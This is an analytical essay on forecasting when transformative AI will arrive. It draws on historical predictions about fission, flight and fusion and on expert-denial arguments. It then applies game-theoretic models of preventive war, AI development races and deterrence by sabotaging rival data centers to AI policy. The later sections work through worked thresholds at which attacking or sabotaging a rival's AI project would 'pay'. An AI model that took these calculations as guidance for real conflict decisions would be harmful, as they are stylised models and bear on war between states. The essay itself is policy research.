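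(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

The denial halves the chance, so it is real evidence, but 10% is still high enough to prepare for.

The result depends on the 90% and the 40%, and the Rutherford story isn't enough to estimate either. To estimate the 40%, a historian would need a list of technologies that were about to arrive and a count of how often experts denied it. Fission is one entry on that list, and Rutherford's denial shows only that the rate isn't zero. To estimate the 90%, the historian would need the same count for technologies that were far off. Suppose experts denied only 5% of the technologies that were near and 99% of those that were far off. A denial would then cut the 20% to about 1%, even though there could still be stories like Rutherford's to find.

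An expert can even have a good record without providing any information. UnHerd, an online magazine, dates Frederick Soddy's claims about atomic energy to as early as 1909. Suppose a sceptic had said every year from then on that there would be no atomic bomb within ten years. The sceptic would have been right from 1909 to 1934 and wrong from 1935 to 1944, which is 26 times out of 36, or 72%. But the sceptic gives the same answer whether or not the bomb is near, so both rates in the calculation are 100%, and the chance stays at 20%.

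The UnHerd essay argues that an educated person in the early 1930s, seeing Soddy and Rutherford disagree, should have been uncertain and therefore a little scared. It gives the same advice about AI, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of human extinction while Yann LeCun, another founder of modern AI, calls the idea ridiculous. The advice is sensible, but "uncertain" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance. It also doesn't mean that Soddy had better information than Rutherford about dates, since neither knew of a method that would work.

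Some people go further and treat a denial as a good sign for the technology. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) half-jokingly cites the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. For a denial to raise the 20% chance above 50%, experts would have to be more than four times as likely to deny a technology that is near as one that is far off, and nobody has shown that they are.

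An expert's reasons can be more informative than the expert's confidence. Rutherford had done the arithmetic on proton beams, and he was right about them. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (Windows on Theory, 2023) quotes a 1942 letter to Stalin in which the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov complained about a much weaker argument against uranium, that it would be "too good" if the problem could be solved. An AI researcher who says that language models alone will never reach AGI is arguing as Rutherford did. The researcher could be right about language models but wrong about when AGI will arrive if someone finds another method.

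This argument mattered more in 2017 than it does in late 2026, because many experts no longer deny that AGI could be near. In the worked example, the chance would rise from 20% to 60% if experts didn't deny it. But experts can also be too optimistic, as Herbert Simon was in 1965, and Rutherford's mistake is no reason to trust an expert who predicts that AGI will arrive soon.

### Are the famous cases fair evidence?

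Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all draw on the same few cases. Aird suspects that they influenced one another, and that they either looked for forecasting failures or remembered the ones that suited their point. He notes that someone looking for such failures could probably find four whether experts' forecasts are right 1% or 99% of the time. The four cases therefore show that experts can be badly wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often.

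He also has doubts about the individual cases, because Rutherford's remark helped provoke the work that refuted it, Fermi meant a ten percent chance when he said "remote", and governments kept the bomb secret during a war.

Readers of the essay disputed several of these points. One replied that it makes little difference whether an expert's forecast is wrong or merely misleading. If AI researchers privately give AGI a 10% chance but call it "remote", the public can't learn from them that it might be close. Aird answered that people can ask for a number, as Rabi did with Fermi. Surveys of AI researchers now routinely ask for one, which removes some of the problem.

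The same reader made the stronger point that, less than four years before he oversaw the first chain reaction, Fermi lacked most of the information that would have settled the question, whatever number he gave. His case shows how little even the best expert may know, but it is a poor example of overconfidence. Yudkowsky also recalls that in 1940 Fermi put useful fission power fifty years away, but says he no longer has the source, so this story shouldn't count for much.

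Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, argued that even hand-picked cases are informative if there weren't many to pick from. If history contains only 100 technologies as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and both of these took almost everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of such technologies did. This minimum doesn't require a random sample. But 2% is low, and it depends on someone's list of the top 100 and on what counts as a surprise, since newspapers were discussing atomic bombs years before Hiroshima.

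Another commenter objected that critics can always find some reason not to count a failed prediction. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the cases before checking what experts had said. Kokotajlo suggested starting with AI Impacts' list of sudden jumps in technology and finding out how surprised people were at the time. Such jumps are unusual, so this wouldn't be a perfect sample either, but it would be a much better test than four well-known stories.

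### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they fear looking foolish. In his view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

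He gives several reasons why AGI will have no such alarm:

- The most knowledgeable people decide how fast a field moves, so everyone else will underestimate how close the leaders are.
- Researchers judge how hard AGI is by how hard their work is with today's tools. Yudkowsky estimated that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.
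- When AI does something impressive, people can always say that the task was easier than it looked. Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion in 1997 mostly taught researchers that a computer could win at chess without general intelligence.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said AI would not score 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, the best score on the schemas rose unexpectedly, though not to 80%.

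He takes the silence as evidence that the panel had no real model behind its long timelines. That is plausible, but the researchers also had reason to hesitate because Demis Hassabis was in the room, and they knew he might set DeepMind to work on whatever they named.

Grace (2021) agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but doubts that people are waiting for an alarm, or that alarms work as he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even while a fire alarm rang. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had been reluctant to leave before finishing their meals. She thinks people usually respond to danger because evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few brave people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and that fear of embarrassment slows this process but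 doesn't stop it.

Events since then fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky expected AGI timelines to stay about equally murky until very near the end, and thought respectable people might start saying "ten years" only very soon before AGI arrived. But forecasters on Metaculus already put general AI ten years away in 2023, and by 2026 the head of a leading AI company was calling for a slowdown. Either AGI is now very close, or people became willing to say "ten years" much earlier than Yudkowsky expected.

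His narrower claim, that no sign will convince everyone, has held up well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since managed them all, and most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, suggested watching for other achievements as "canaries", or early warnings. A reply to him, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, points out that canaries are useful only if they come well before AGI, but nobody knows how long the gap would be.

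The fission case also supports only the narrower claim. The Paris team's neutron count gave physicists a clear warning more than six years before Hiroshima, but it led to no general agreement about what to do.

### Powered flight

Flight is a useful comparison because no wartime government was keeping the inventors' work secret. Ord and Yudkowsky both cite Wilbur Wright's prediction in 1901, two years before the first flight, that people would not fly for fifty years. Ord's only evidence is a speech Wright gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, in which he recalled saying this to his brother Orville.

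As Aird points out, Wright may have misremembered the remark, invented it to make a better story or said it in a moment of frustration. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Wright predicted a thousand years, rather than the 50 in the speech, so the exact number deserves little trust. Wright also made the remark privately, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts make in public.

Even a sincere "fifty years" could have been a reasonable forecast. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compares the wait for a breakthrough to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up, which is a constant hazard rate. If Wright had such a rate in mind, with a median date fifty years away, his chance of flight within two years was:

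1 − 0.5^(2/50) ≈ 2.7%

An event with a 2.7% chance is surprising, but one such event doesn't show that the forecast was foolish.

The brothers also learned a great deal after 1901. Their glider had performed badly that summer, so they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes themselves. Their 1902 glider flew well. More than a year before the first powered flight, anyone who knew these results had good reason to expect it much sooner.

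The *New York Times* writer who put flight at least a million years away didn't know about this work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the article's reasoning, which started from a guess that evolution would need a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flyer, and ten thousand if the bird had no wings. The writer was reasoning from how slowly nature works, with no information about what engineers were doing.

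Flight therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that the leaders in a field may know much more than everyone else, even without a secret military program. He adds that some prominent people still called flight impossible four years after the Wrights first flew. But the brothers flew in front of few witnesses and guarded their design, while hundreds of millions of people use AI. A company could hide its best model, but the public already has some idea of what the technology can do.

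### Controlled fusion

Controlled fusion would produce power by joining light nuclei. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that scientists would find a way to release this energy within two decades. He had good reasons for optimism. Fusion powers the sun, and the United States had set off a fusion explosion in 1952. Physicists were also working out how hot and dense the fuel had to be, and for how long, to produce more energy than it used.

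An experiment first passed one version of that test in December 2022, at the National Ignition Facility in California. Lasers delivered about 2 megajoules of energy to a target, and fusion released about 3. But the lasers used roughly 300 megajoules of electricity, so the facility as a whole was far from producing power. No company sells electricity from fusion today.

| Technology | Forecast | What happened |
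|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Wilbur Wright, 1901: not for fifty years (by his own later account) | First flight after two years |
| Fission chain reaction | Fermi, 1939: 10% chance that it was possible | Achieved in less than four years |
| Controlled fusion | Bhabha, 1955: within two decades | More energy out than the lasers delivered after 67 years; still no commercial power |

These three forecasts are as hand-picked as Ord's and Yudkowsky's, so they can't show whether experts usually predict too early or too late. But they show how easily someone could reach the opposite conclusion by choosing a different anecdote. A person who knew only about fusion would expect AGI to take much longer than its supporters say.

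### A possible technology with an unknown date

Fission is also the best support for the argument that a technology can be possible without having a predictable date. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the letter Szilard prepared for President Roosevelt in 1939. Szilard could warn that a bomb might be possible, but he couldn't have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) thinks general-purpose AI needs several conceptual breakthroughs, which he calls inherently unpredictable. He quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who said in 1977 that human-level AI would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take five to 500 years.

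Of the four arguments, this one holds up best, but it is also the least specific. Not knowing when AGI will arrive is a reason to spread a forecast over more years, including later ones, but it is not by itself a reason to expect AGI soon. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AGI could take another ten years or come tomorrow, but they draw most of their examples from technologies that came sooner than people expected.

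The fission story can also make breakthroughs look more sudden than they are. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell says that breakthroughs can happen overnight, citing Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea the next day. Even if Szilard had the idea that quickly, turning it into a technology took almost twelve years and a huge wartime effort.

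AGI may also need fewer new ideas than Russell thought. In 2022 he thought it overly optimistic to suggest that more data and computing power would be enough, and he expected researchers to move back towards systems based on logic and probability over the following decade. AI companies have instead made rapid progress with large neural networks, though the decade isn't over. If existing methods are enough, AGI's arrival date depends less on unpredictable discoveries and more on computing power and money, which forecasters can track.

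When a possible technology arrives also depends partly on how much someone will spend on it. Windows on Theory says that the cost of a new technology tends to fall exponentially, so that something impossible gradually becomes inevitable. Suppose a technology would cost $64 billion today, and the cost halves every two years. A government willing to spend $64 billion could start building now, while one willing to spend only $2 billion would have to wait five halvings, or ten years. A forecaster therefore has to predict what governments or companies will spend as well as what scientists will learn. Fusion shows that costs don't always fall this reliably.

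The date a technology will arrive can become easier to forecast as the project advances, as it did for the uranium bomb by 1944. The physicists knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but AI forecasters don't know which benchmark score, if any, would mean that transformative AI had arrived.

### Does AI research have a critical mass?

In a chain reaction, *k* is the number of further fissions each fission causes. For AI, *k* could stand for the further progress each unit of progress leads to by making AI more helpful in research. If *k* is below 1, as in a chain reaction that dies out, people and AI together would make 1/(1 − *k*) units of progress for every unit people would make alone.

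METR estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If feedback from AI caused all of that increase, *k* would be about 0.47. If it caused half, AI would have made progress 1.45 times as fast, and *k* would be about 0.31. These figures are only illustrative, because a one-off speed-up would not involve a chain reaction.

The formula shows that a threshold could come with warning. Progress would be five times as fast at *k* = 0.8 and ten times as fast at 0.9, before *k* reached 1. In 1942, Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium to their reactor, and used the rising count to predict which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. People outside the project had no such measurements. If AI research has a similar threshold, the public would see it coming only if AI companies published their own measurements. The warning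 could also be short if each new model raised *k* by a large amount.

AI also differs from fission in other ways. A nuclear pile releases almost no useful energy while *k* is well below 1, whereas AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Physicists could measure how many neutrons each fission released, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of how much AI research contributes to later AI research. AI's *k* could also fall as improvements become harder to find or as companies run short of chips.

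Crossing a threshold need not transform the economy either. The National Ignition Facility got more energy out of fusion than its lasers put into the target, but this did not change electricity prices. AI research could similarly start to accelerate by itself while people still had to build factories, test medicines or change laws before the rest of the economy changed.

The chain reaction shows that a process with feedback can change very quickly near a threshold, but it is not evidence that AI research is such a process.

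### Differences that matter for timing

One physical discovery changed the outlook for the bomb within a few months. AI has advanced through many smaller steps, and researchers have measured a lot of them. Someone who follows time horizons or benchmark scores has more evidence to forecast from than a physicist had in 1937, which weakens the argument that AI will surprise nearly everyone. Russell also doesn't expect a single moment when AI exceeds human intelligence, because different abilities develop at different rates. By the time AI is general enough to compare with human intelligence, it will probably be far ahead of people in many areas.

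Physicists, however, had a much better theory than AI researchers do. Windows on Theory points out that they could estimate a bomb's size with pen and paper and roughly predict how plutonium would behave before anyone had made any. AI researchers can't calculate what a new model will be able to do in the same way. One commenter on that essay compares this to discovering nuclear fission before Newton. AI forecasters have better trends but weaker theory, so they may predict the next year or two well and still struggle to predict when AI will transform the economy. This makes the argument about unknown dates stronger for AI than it was for the bomb after 1941.

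Secrecy seemed a clear difference between the two cases in 2020, when Aird described AI research as worryingly open. Kokotajlo replied that researchers might become secretive by the time the most important advances happened. This has partly come true, as AI companies publish less and keep some models unreleased. Still, METR examined Anthropic's research and published its main conclusion, while no outside group published progress reports on the American bomb project. An AI company could therefore surprise the public with a new model, but hiding years of progress would be harder.

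AGI also has no agreed test of success, whereas the bomb would either explode or not. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said AGI already exists. This supports Yudkowsky's narrower claim, because people who can't agree on whether AGI has arrived are unlikely to agree on a sign that it is about to. The lack of a test also makes expert denials harder to judge. Anyone who had called a chain reaction impossible was plainly wrong by the end of December 2, 1942. An expert who says today that AGI is decades away could keep defending that forecast long after AI had taken over most research, by pointing to something AI still can't do.

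## Theories of how an uncertain date affects rivalry and planning

Governments and companies have to act before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive, and their decisions depend partly on when they expect their rivals to get it. The most dangerous response would be a preventive attack, which a state launches to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Political scientists have modeled when such an attack would be rational for a government. Most had armies and territory in mind, so their models are more useful for identifying which beliefs about AI would be dangerous than for predicting what any government will do.

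### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys things both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders fight anyway. One reason is that they hide what they know about their own strength and resolve. Another is the commitment problem. No higher authority can make a state keep its word, so a settlement that suits both sides today can fail because one will have a reason to break it later.

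Suppose state A is about to become much stronger than state B. To avoid an attack, A promises to treat B generously forever. Once A is stronger, it can demand more, and B will have to give in because fighting would be worse. B can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

In Fearon's model, A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ today and rises to *p*₂ in the next period, where it stays. A benefit one period later is worth *δ* times as much as the same benefit now, and war costs B an amount *c*. Even if A gives B the whole stake today, B does better by attacking when:

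*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

In one example, *δ* is 0.9, A's chance of winning rises from 30% to 70%, and war costs B 2, where 1 is the value of holding the whole stake for one period. Attacking now is worth 5 to B on average. Peace is worth at most 1.9, because A will take nine-tenths of the stake in every later period.

B attacks here because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears an invasion. This can happen even if A isn't aggressive and the two states agree completely about how strong each is and will be. Similarly, a government could feel threatened by a rival's AI even if it were sure the rival would never start a war.

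Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk a war but didn't cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. He adds that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. In the European diplomacy of earlier centuries, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

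The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in a single period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose A is growing stronger relative to B, war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, and both care about the future almost as much as the present. B attacks if A's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points in one period, because a 25-point shift in the chance of winning the remaining 80% equals the 20% that war would destroy (0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2). If each period is a year, a rise of 40 points in one year is enough to cause a war. If the same rise takes four years, at ten points a year, A can keep B satisfied with a series of concessions.

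A period in this model is the time between chances to bargain. If AI transformed military power over six months and two governments needed a year to negotiate an agreement, they would face the whole change at once. The forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development are therefore the most worrying for relations between states, even if slower progress would lead to the same result.

### How likely must the breakthrough be?

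Both states in these examples know when the shift will come. With AI they don't, so a government has to weigh the harm it would certainly suffer by attacking against a loss that may never happen.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. One of them expects to lose 40 of it if its rival achieves a breakthrough in AI, and an attack would cost it 15. Let *q* be the chance that the breakthrough comes before the government next gets to decide. If an attack would certainly stop the breakthrough, it pays when:

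40*q* > 15, so *q* > 37.5%

If the attack works only half the time, it prevents an average loss of 20*q*, and *q* must exceed 75% for the attack to be worthwhile. If the attack always works but the rival would hand over 10 today to avoid it, attacking also means giving up that 10. The attack is then worthwhile only if 40*q* > 25, or *q* is above 62.5%.

To connect this to a forecast, suppose the government reconsiders every two years and the hazard rate is constant. If the median forecast date is six years away, the chance of a breakthrough within two years is 21%, rising to 50% if the median is two years away. The last column shows how close the median must be for an attack to be worthwhile.

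| Situation | Attack pays if *q* is above | Median date closer than |
|---|---|---|
| Attack always works | 37.5% | 2.9 years |
| Attack always works, but the rival would concede 10 | 62.5% | 1.4 years |
| Attack works half the time | 75% | 1 year |

A government whose median forecast puts the breakthrough six years away wouldn't attack in any of these cases, even though a constant hazard makes the breakthrough certain eventually. It can wait two years and decide again, so only the risk during those two years counts. Believing that the breakthrough is close is therefore much more dangerous than believing that it will happen.

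This changes if the government can't wait. If the rival were about to move its data centers out of reach of an attack, this would be the last chance to stop it. The government would then have to weigh the full loss from the eventual breakthrough, and attacking would be worthwhile in all three cases, as long as the government cared as much about a distant loss as a near one.

A mistaken belief that a breakthrough is near could still lead a government to attack. Eli Lifland's latest revision moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from roughly four years away to one. Assuming a constant hazard, that raises the chance of its arrival within two years from 29% to 75%. Such an AI would not shift power between states by itself, and a government may not believe one forecaster. But if a government did treat it as the breakthrough it feared, the revision alone could make an attack look worthwhile,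 without any change in what its rival was doing.

The result also depends heavily on the cost of 15. A war between nuclear powers could easily cost more than the 40 that the attack is meant to save, in which case no value of *q* would justify attacking. The example therefore applies better to limited attacks, or to states that expect their attack to stay limited.

### Investments that a rival cannot see

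Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make, rather than from faster economic growth. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack keeps the peace. Monteiro's earlier summary in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* explains that the state doesn't invest because it knows that doing so would provoke an attack.

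Hidden investments are more dangerous. A state may hope to finish before its rivals notice, when it will be stronger and they can no longer stop it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building anything.

A large AI data center is hard to hide, but its size doesn't show what the software inside can do, and companies already keep some of their best models unreleased. The threat of attack may also deter AI investment less than it deters a weapons program. Companies build data centers because they expect to make money, and a government would be reluctant to give up that income to satisfy a rival. The rival also can't tell from outside whether a data center is serving customers or training a system for military use.

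Leaders can't clear up this uncertainty by telling each other the truth. As Fearon explains, a state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or hide it to avoid an attack, so its rivals have little reason to believe what it says. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan about an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight, which would have made the plan less likely to work. A state with a secret AI advantage in cyberattacks would have a similar problem, because demonstrating the advantage would help its rival fix the weakness.

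But more information doesn't always prevent war. Powell gives the example of 1930s Britain, which became more willing to fight as it grew more certain about Hitler's aims. Better AI forecasts could make war more or less likely. Evidence that a breakthrough is far away would calm a worried government, while reliable evidence that it is a year away could push the same government towards an attack.

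The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's ideas to AI and claims that hidden information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Fearon's reasoning supports this only if leaders expect a large, sudden shift in power soon. Leaders who expect AI to spread gradually, or expect to catch up soon after a rival's breakthrough, have much less reason to attack.

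A state can also respond with measures short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining state that doesn't know whether its rival is hostile. If the state does nothing, a hostile rival can gain a lot by pretending to be friendly. Limiting the rival's growth a little reduces that gain, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is enough to prevent an attack even when the power shift is large. Restrictions on the sale of advanced chips could be such a limit for AI. But the argument doesn't apply when the declining state already knows that its rival's goals conflict with its own.

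### Races and what the racers know

Competition can be dangerous even if nobody attacks, because developers may skip safety work to finish first. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They found that the danger can increase when the teams know more about one another.

A two-team version shows why. Each team has a skill level between 0 and 1 and chooses how much safety to provide, also between 0 and 1. The team with the higher value of skill minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Each team cares only about winning without a disaster, and all skill levels are equally likely.

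If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, each chooses a safety level of one half. Cutting safety further would make winning more likely, but it would reduce the value of winning by more. The chance of disaster is therefore 50%.

If both skill levels are public, the leading team can't choose a safety level higher than its lead without being overtaken. For example, if it leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.4, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.1, and it will, because a small chance of winning safely is better than none. The average lead between two such teams is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

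Knowing a rival's position raises the risk in this example when the lead is smaller than one half and lowers it when the lead is larger. With a lead of 0.1 the chance of disaster is 90%, and with a lead of 0.7 it is 30%. More competitors raise the risk, because the top two are usually closer together. With five teams the average lead is one sixth, and the chance of disaster is 83%. The teams can choose more safety if losing matters less to them. If each valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the leader could choose twice as much safety with the same lead.

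The model leaves out time, but a rival's expected date affects the race in a similar way. Suppose a company wants to delay an AI system by a year to test it. If its rival has a constant hazard rate and a median date six years away, the rival has an 11% chance of succeeding during that year. If the median is two years away, the chance is 29%. A company that believes its rival is close therefore sees more risk in the same safety work, whether or not the belief is true.

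The history of the atomic bomb shows that ignorance can speed up a race too. In late 1942, after the first reactor had worked in Chicago, American scientists began to worry that Germany had been running reactors for years and could use radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies. Ord describes how they started theoretical work on such a weapon in 1943, working out which materials would be most harmful and how to spread them. They stopped after deciding that Germany was unlikely to try it. Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb in 1942, and knowing this might also have led some American scientists to stop working on their own bomb.

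But Germany would very likely have expanded its nuclear program in 1942 if it had known how well the Americans were doing. Ord concludes that news of a close rival usually speeds up a race and news of a distant one slows it down. The effect of sharing information depends on how close the rivals really are and how much they fear what they don't know. In the two-team example too, the size of the lead determines whether information helps.

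Uncertainty about whether a technology is possible can also slow a race. Ord compares a government deciding whether to build a bomb to a bidder in an auction where everyone pays but only the winner gets anything. The government doesn't know how much it must spend, and if it spends too little, it gets no weapon. Proof that a bomb could work removed much of that risk, and the Soviet Union expanded its program immediately after Hiroshima. A convincing demonstration of AI that could do most AI research might likewise lead governments that have so far invested little to expand their programs.

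Forecasts can add to this pressure. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chip makers later treated it as a schedule they had to keep, partly because they expected their competitors to keep it. A forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon could likewise attract money and researchers, which would help the forecast come true.

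### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centers. The threat of sabotage would deter states from trying.

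A government loses far less by launching a covert cyberattack than by starting a war, so a threat of sabotage is easier to believe. In the example with a feared loss of 40, if attempting sabotage brings a loss of 3 and works half the time, it is worthwhile when 20*q* > 3, or when *q* is above 15%. That threshold is below the 21% that a median six years away implies, so a government could want to sabotage a project that it would not start a war over.

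But sabotage can lead to war. If it has a 30% chance of starting a war that costs 15, the expected cost rises from 3 to 7.5, and *q* must exceed 37.5%. As with an open attack, whether the threat is credible then depends on how close the government thinks the breakthrough is.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025 to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if someone attacks it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to threaten to attack a rival that hasn't attacked anyone, to stop it from gaining a capability. This raises the problems of preventive war, including the need to judge how close the rival is to that capability and whether the attack would work.

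Nuclear deterrence also has a clear line, since everyone would know if a city had been bombed. Governments have not agreed on a test for AGI or on the point at which an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. Even a successful strike on a data center would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

The risk of mistaken sabotage also grows with the number of states able to carry it out. When several parties can each act alone, the one with the most extreme judgement tends to decide what happens. Bostrom and colleagues, in work that Ord describes, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five states could sabotage a project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous breakthrough is close. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties pool their estimates and act on the middle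 one. Fermi did something like this in March 1939, when he wanted to publish results on the chain reaction but accepted the majority's decision after Szilard and Edward Teller disagreed. Rival governments would find it much harder to agree to a vote.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make their AI projects more transparent. Debs and Monteiro's results support this, because the threat of attack prevents war only when rivals can see what they are threatening to attack. But in *Racing to the precipice*, teams take greater risks when they can see that they are nearly level. Opening AI projects to inspection could therefore prevent a mistaken attack but lead teams in a close race to take more risks, unless the inspectors check safety as well as progress.

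### Fermi's and Szilard's ideas of caution

Governments that rule out an attack still have to decide which date to prepare for. Advising them to make a conservative assumption doesn't help much, because "conservative" can mean either playing down a possibility, as Fermi did with the chain reaction, or preparing for it, as Szilard wanted.

Ord explains that scientists usually use "conservative" as Fermi did, for the careful assumption that their results won't overturn accepted theory or change the world. When a lot is at stake, people more often use it as Szilard did, for the assumption that things could be more dangerous than they seem. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico. AI researchers thought it conservative to assume that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety experts thought it conservative to assume that it would be faster.

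Fermi's meaning suits a scientist deciding what to believe, while Szilard's suits an official deciding what to prepare for. An official can think that transformative AI will probably arrive after 2040 and still prepare for it to arrive in 2029. If someone reports that cautious date as a best estimate, a foreign government may conclude that its rival expects a breakthrough by 2029.

### Preparing too early and too late

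Sarma and colleagues set out the usual argument for preparing for an early date. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and countries with better plans could gain an advantage. If governments prepare and it arrives in 2050 instead, they will have paid early for people and laboratories that can test AI systems, which would be useful anyway.

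Suppose a program costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 50 if AI arrived within two years. It is worth paying for if the chance of that is above 10%, so a government whose median forecast is six years away should go ahead. If the program would prevent only a fifth of the loss, the chance would have to be above 50%, and the same government should not go ahead. Justifying a program therefore requires showing that it would reduce the possible loss, even when that loss is enormous.

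Sarma and colleagues distinguish between policies that make sense whenever transformative AI arrives and policies that depend on the date. The first group includes technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and regular contact with other countries. In the second group, imposing strict safety rules immediately makes sense if the date is early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is later. Officials should say openly which date such a policy depends on, so that they know when to reconsider it.

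They also recommend watching different evidence for different policies:

| Policy | What should prompt action |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, even in an unreleased model |
| Research, computing and training | Nothing in particular; support should be steady |
| Help for workers | Measured effects on jobs, wages and productivity |

A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so the advice for security is to assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Governments have longer to respond to job losses if these build up over years, but they still need to start some preparations before the losses appear, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation and administration.

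Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose clear triggers for reassessing their plans, but warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee.

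This is sensible, but a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore, especially if the people who have to act never believed in the early date. Governments could commit in advance to smaller steps, such as holding a review within a month or giving evaluators access to a company's unreleased models, without deciding the whole response. They would also need to check often whether the trigger has been met. Sarma and colleagues note that AI could become transformative in the late 2020s, and if so, an annual assessment would be too slow.

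### The case against planning mainly for early dates

Preparing for an early date has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Badly designed rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open research and make it harder to use AI for defense. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued because of such rules. Sarma and colleagues point out that these drawbacks are spread out and appear late, so people tend to underestimate them compared with a vivid disaster. Taken far enough, the argument that it is better to be early would justify almost any amount of spending.

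Very early dates also reduce the value of slow projects. Suppose a new testing institute takes four years to build. With a constant hazard, the chance that AI arrives before the institute is ready is 75% if the median is two years away and 37% if it is six years away. A government convinced of the early date should prefer measures it can finish in months. If there are few of those, most of the good it can do may be in scenarios where AI comes later. Sarma and colleagues accept that under the shortest timelines much of what they recommend would come too late, and they conclude that governments should start now with whatever they can do fastest.

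According to the theories of rivalry, a government that publicly plans for a breakthrough in two years also risks convincing its rivals that it is about to make one. They could then cut their own safety work, hide their projects or consider sabotage. Hiring more people to evaluate AI is unlikely to provoke these responses, but a rapid military program might.

Early dates still deserve attention, but the date used for planning should depend on the decision, which may require more precision than Sarma and colleagues suggest. They say that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes little practical difference to decision-makers. That is reasonable for a retraining program that will take years to set up either way. But for a government considering a preventive attack, moving the expected date from four years away to one could change the decision.

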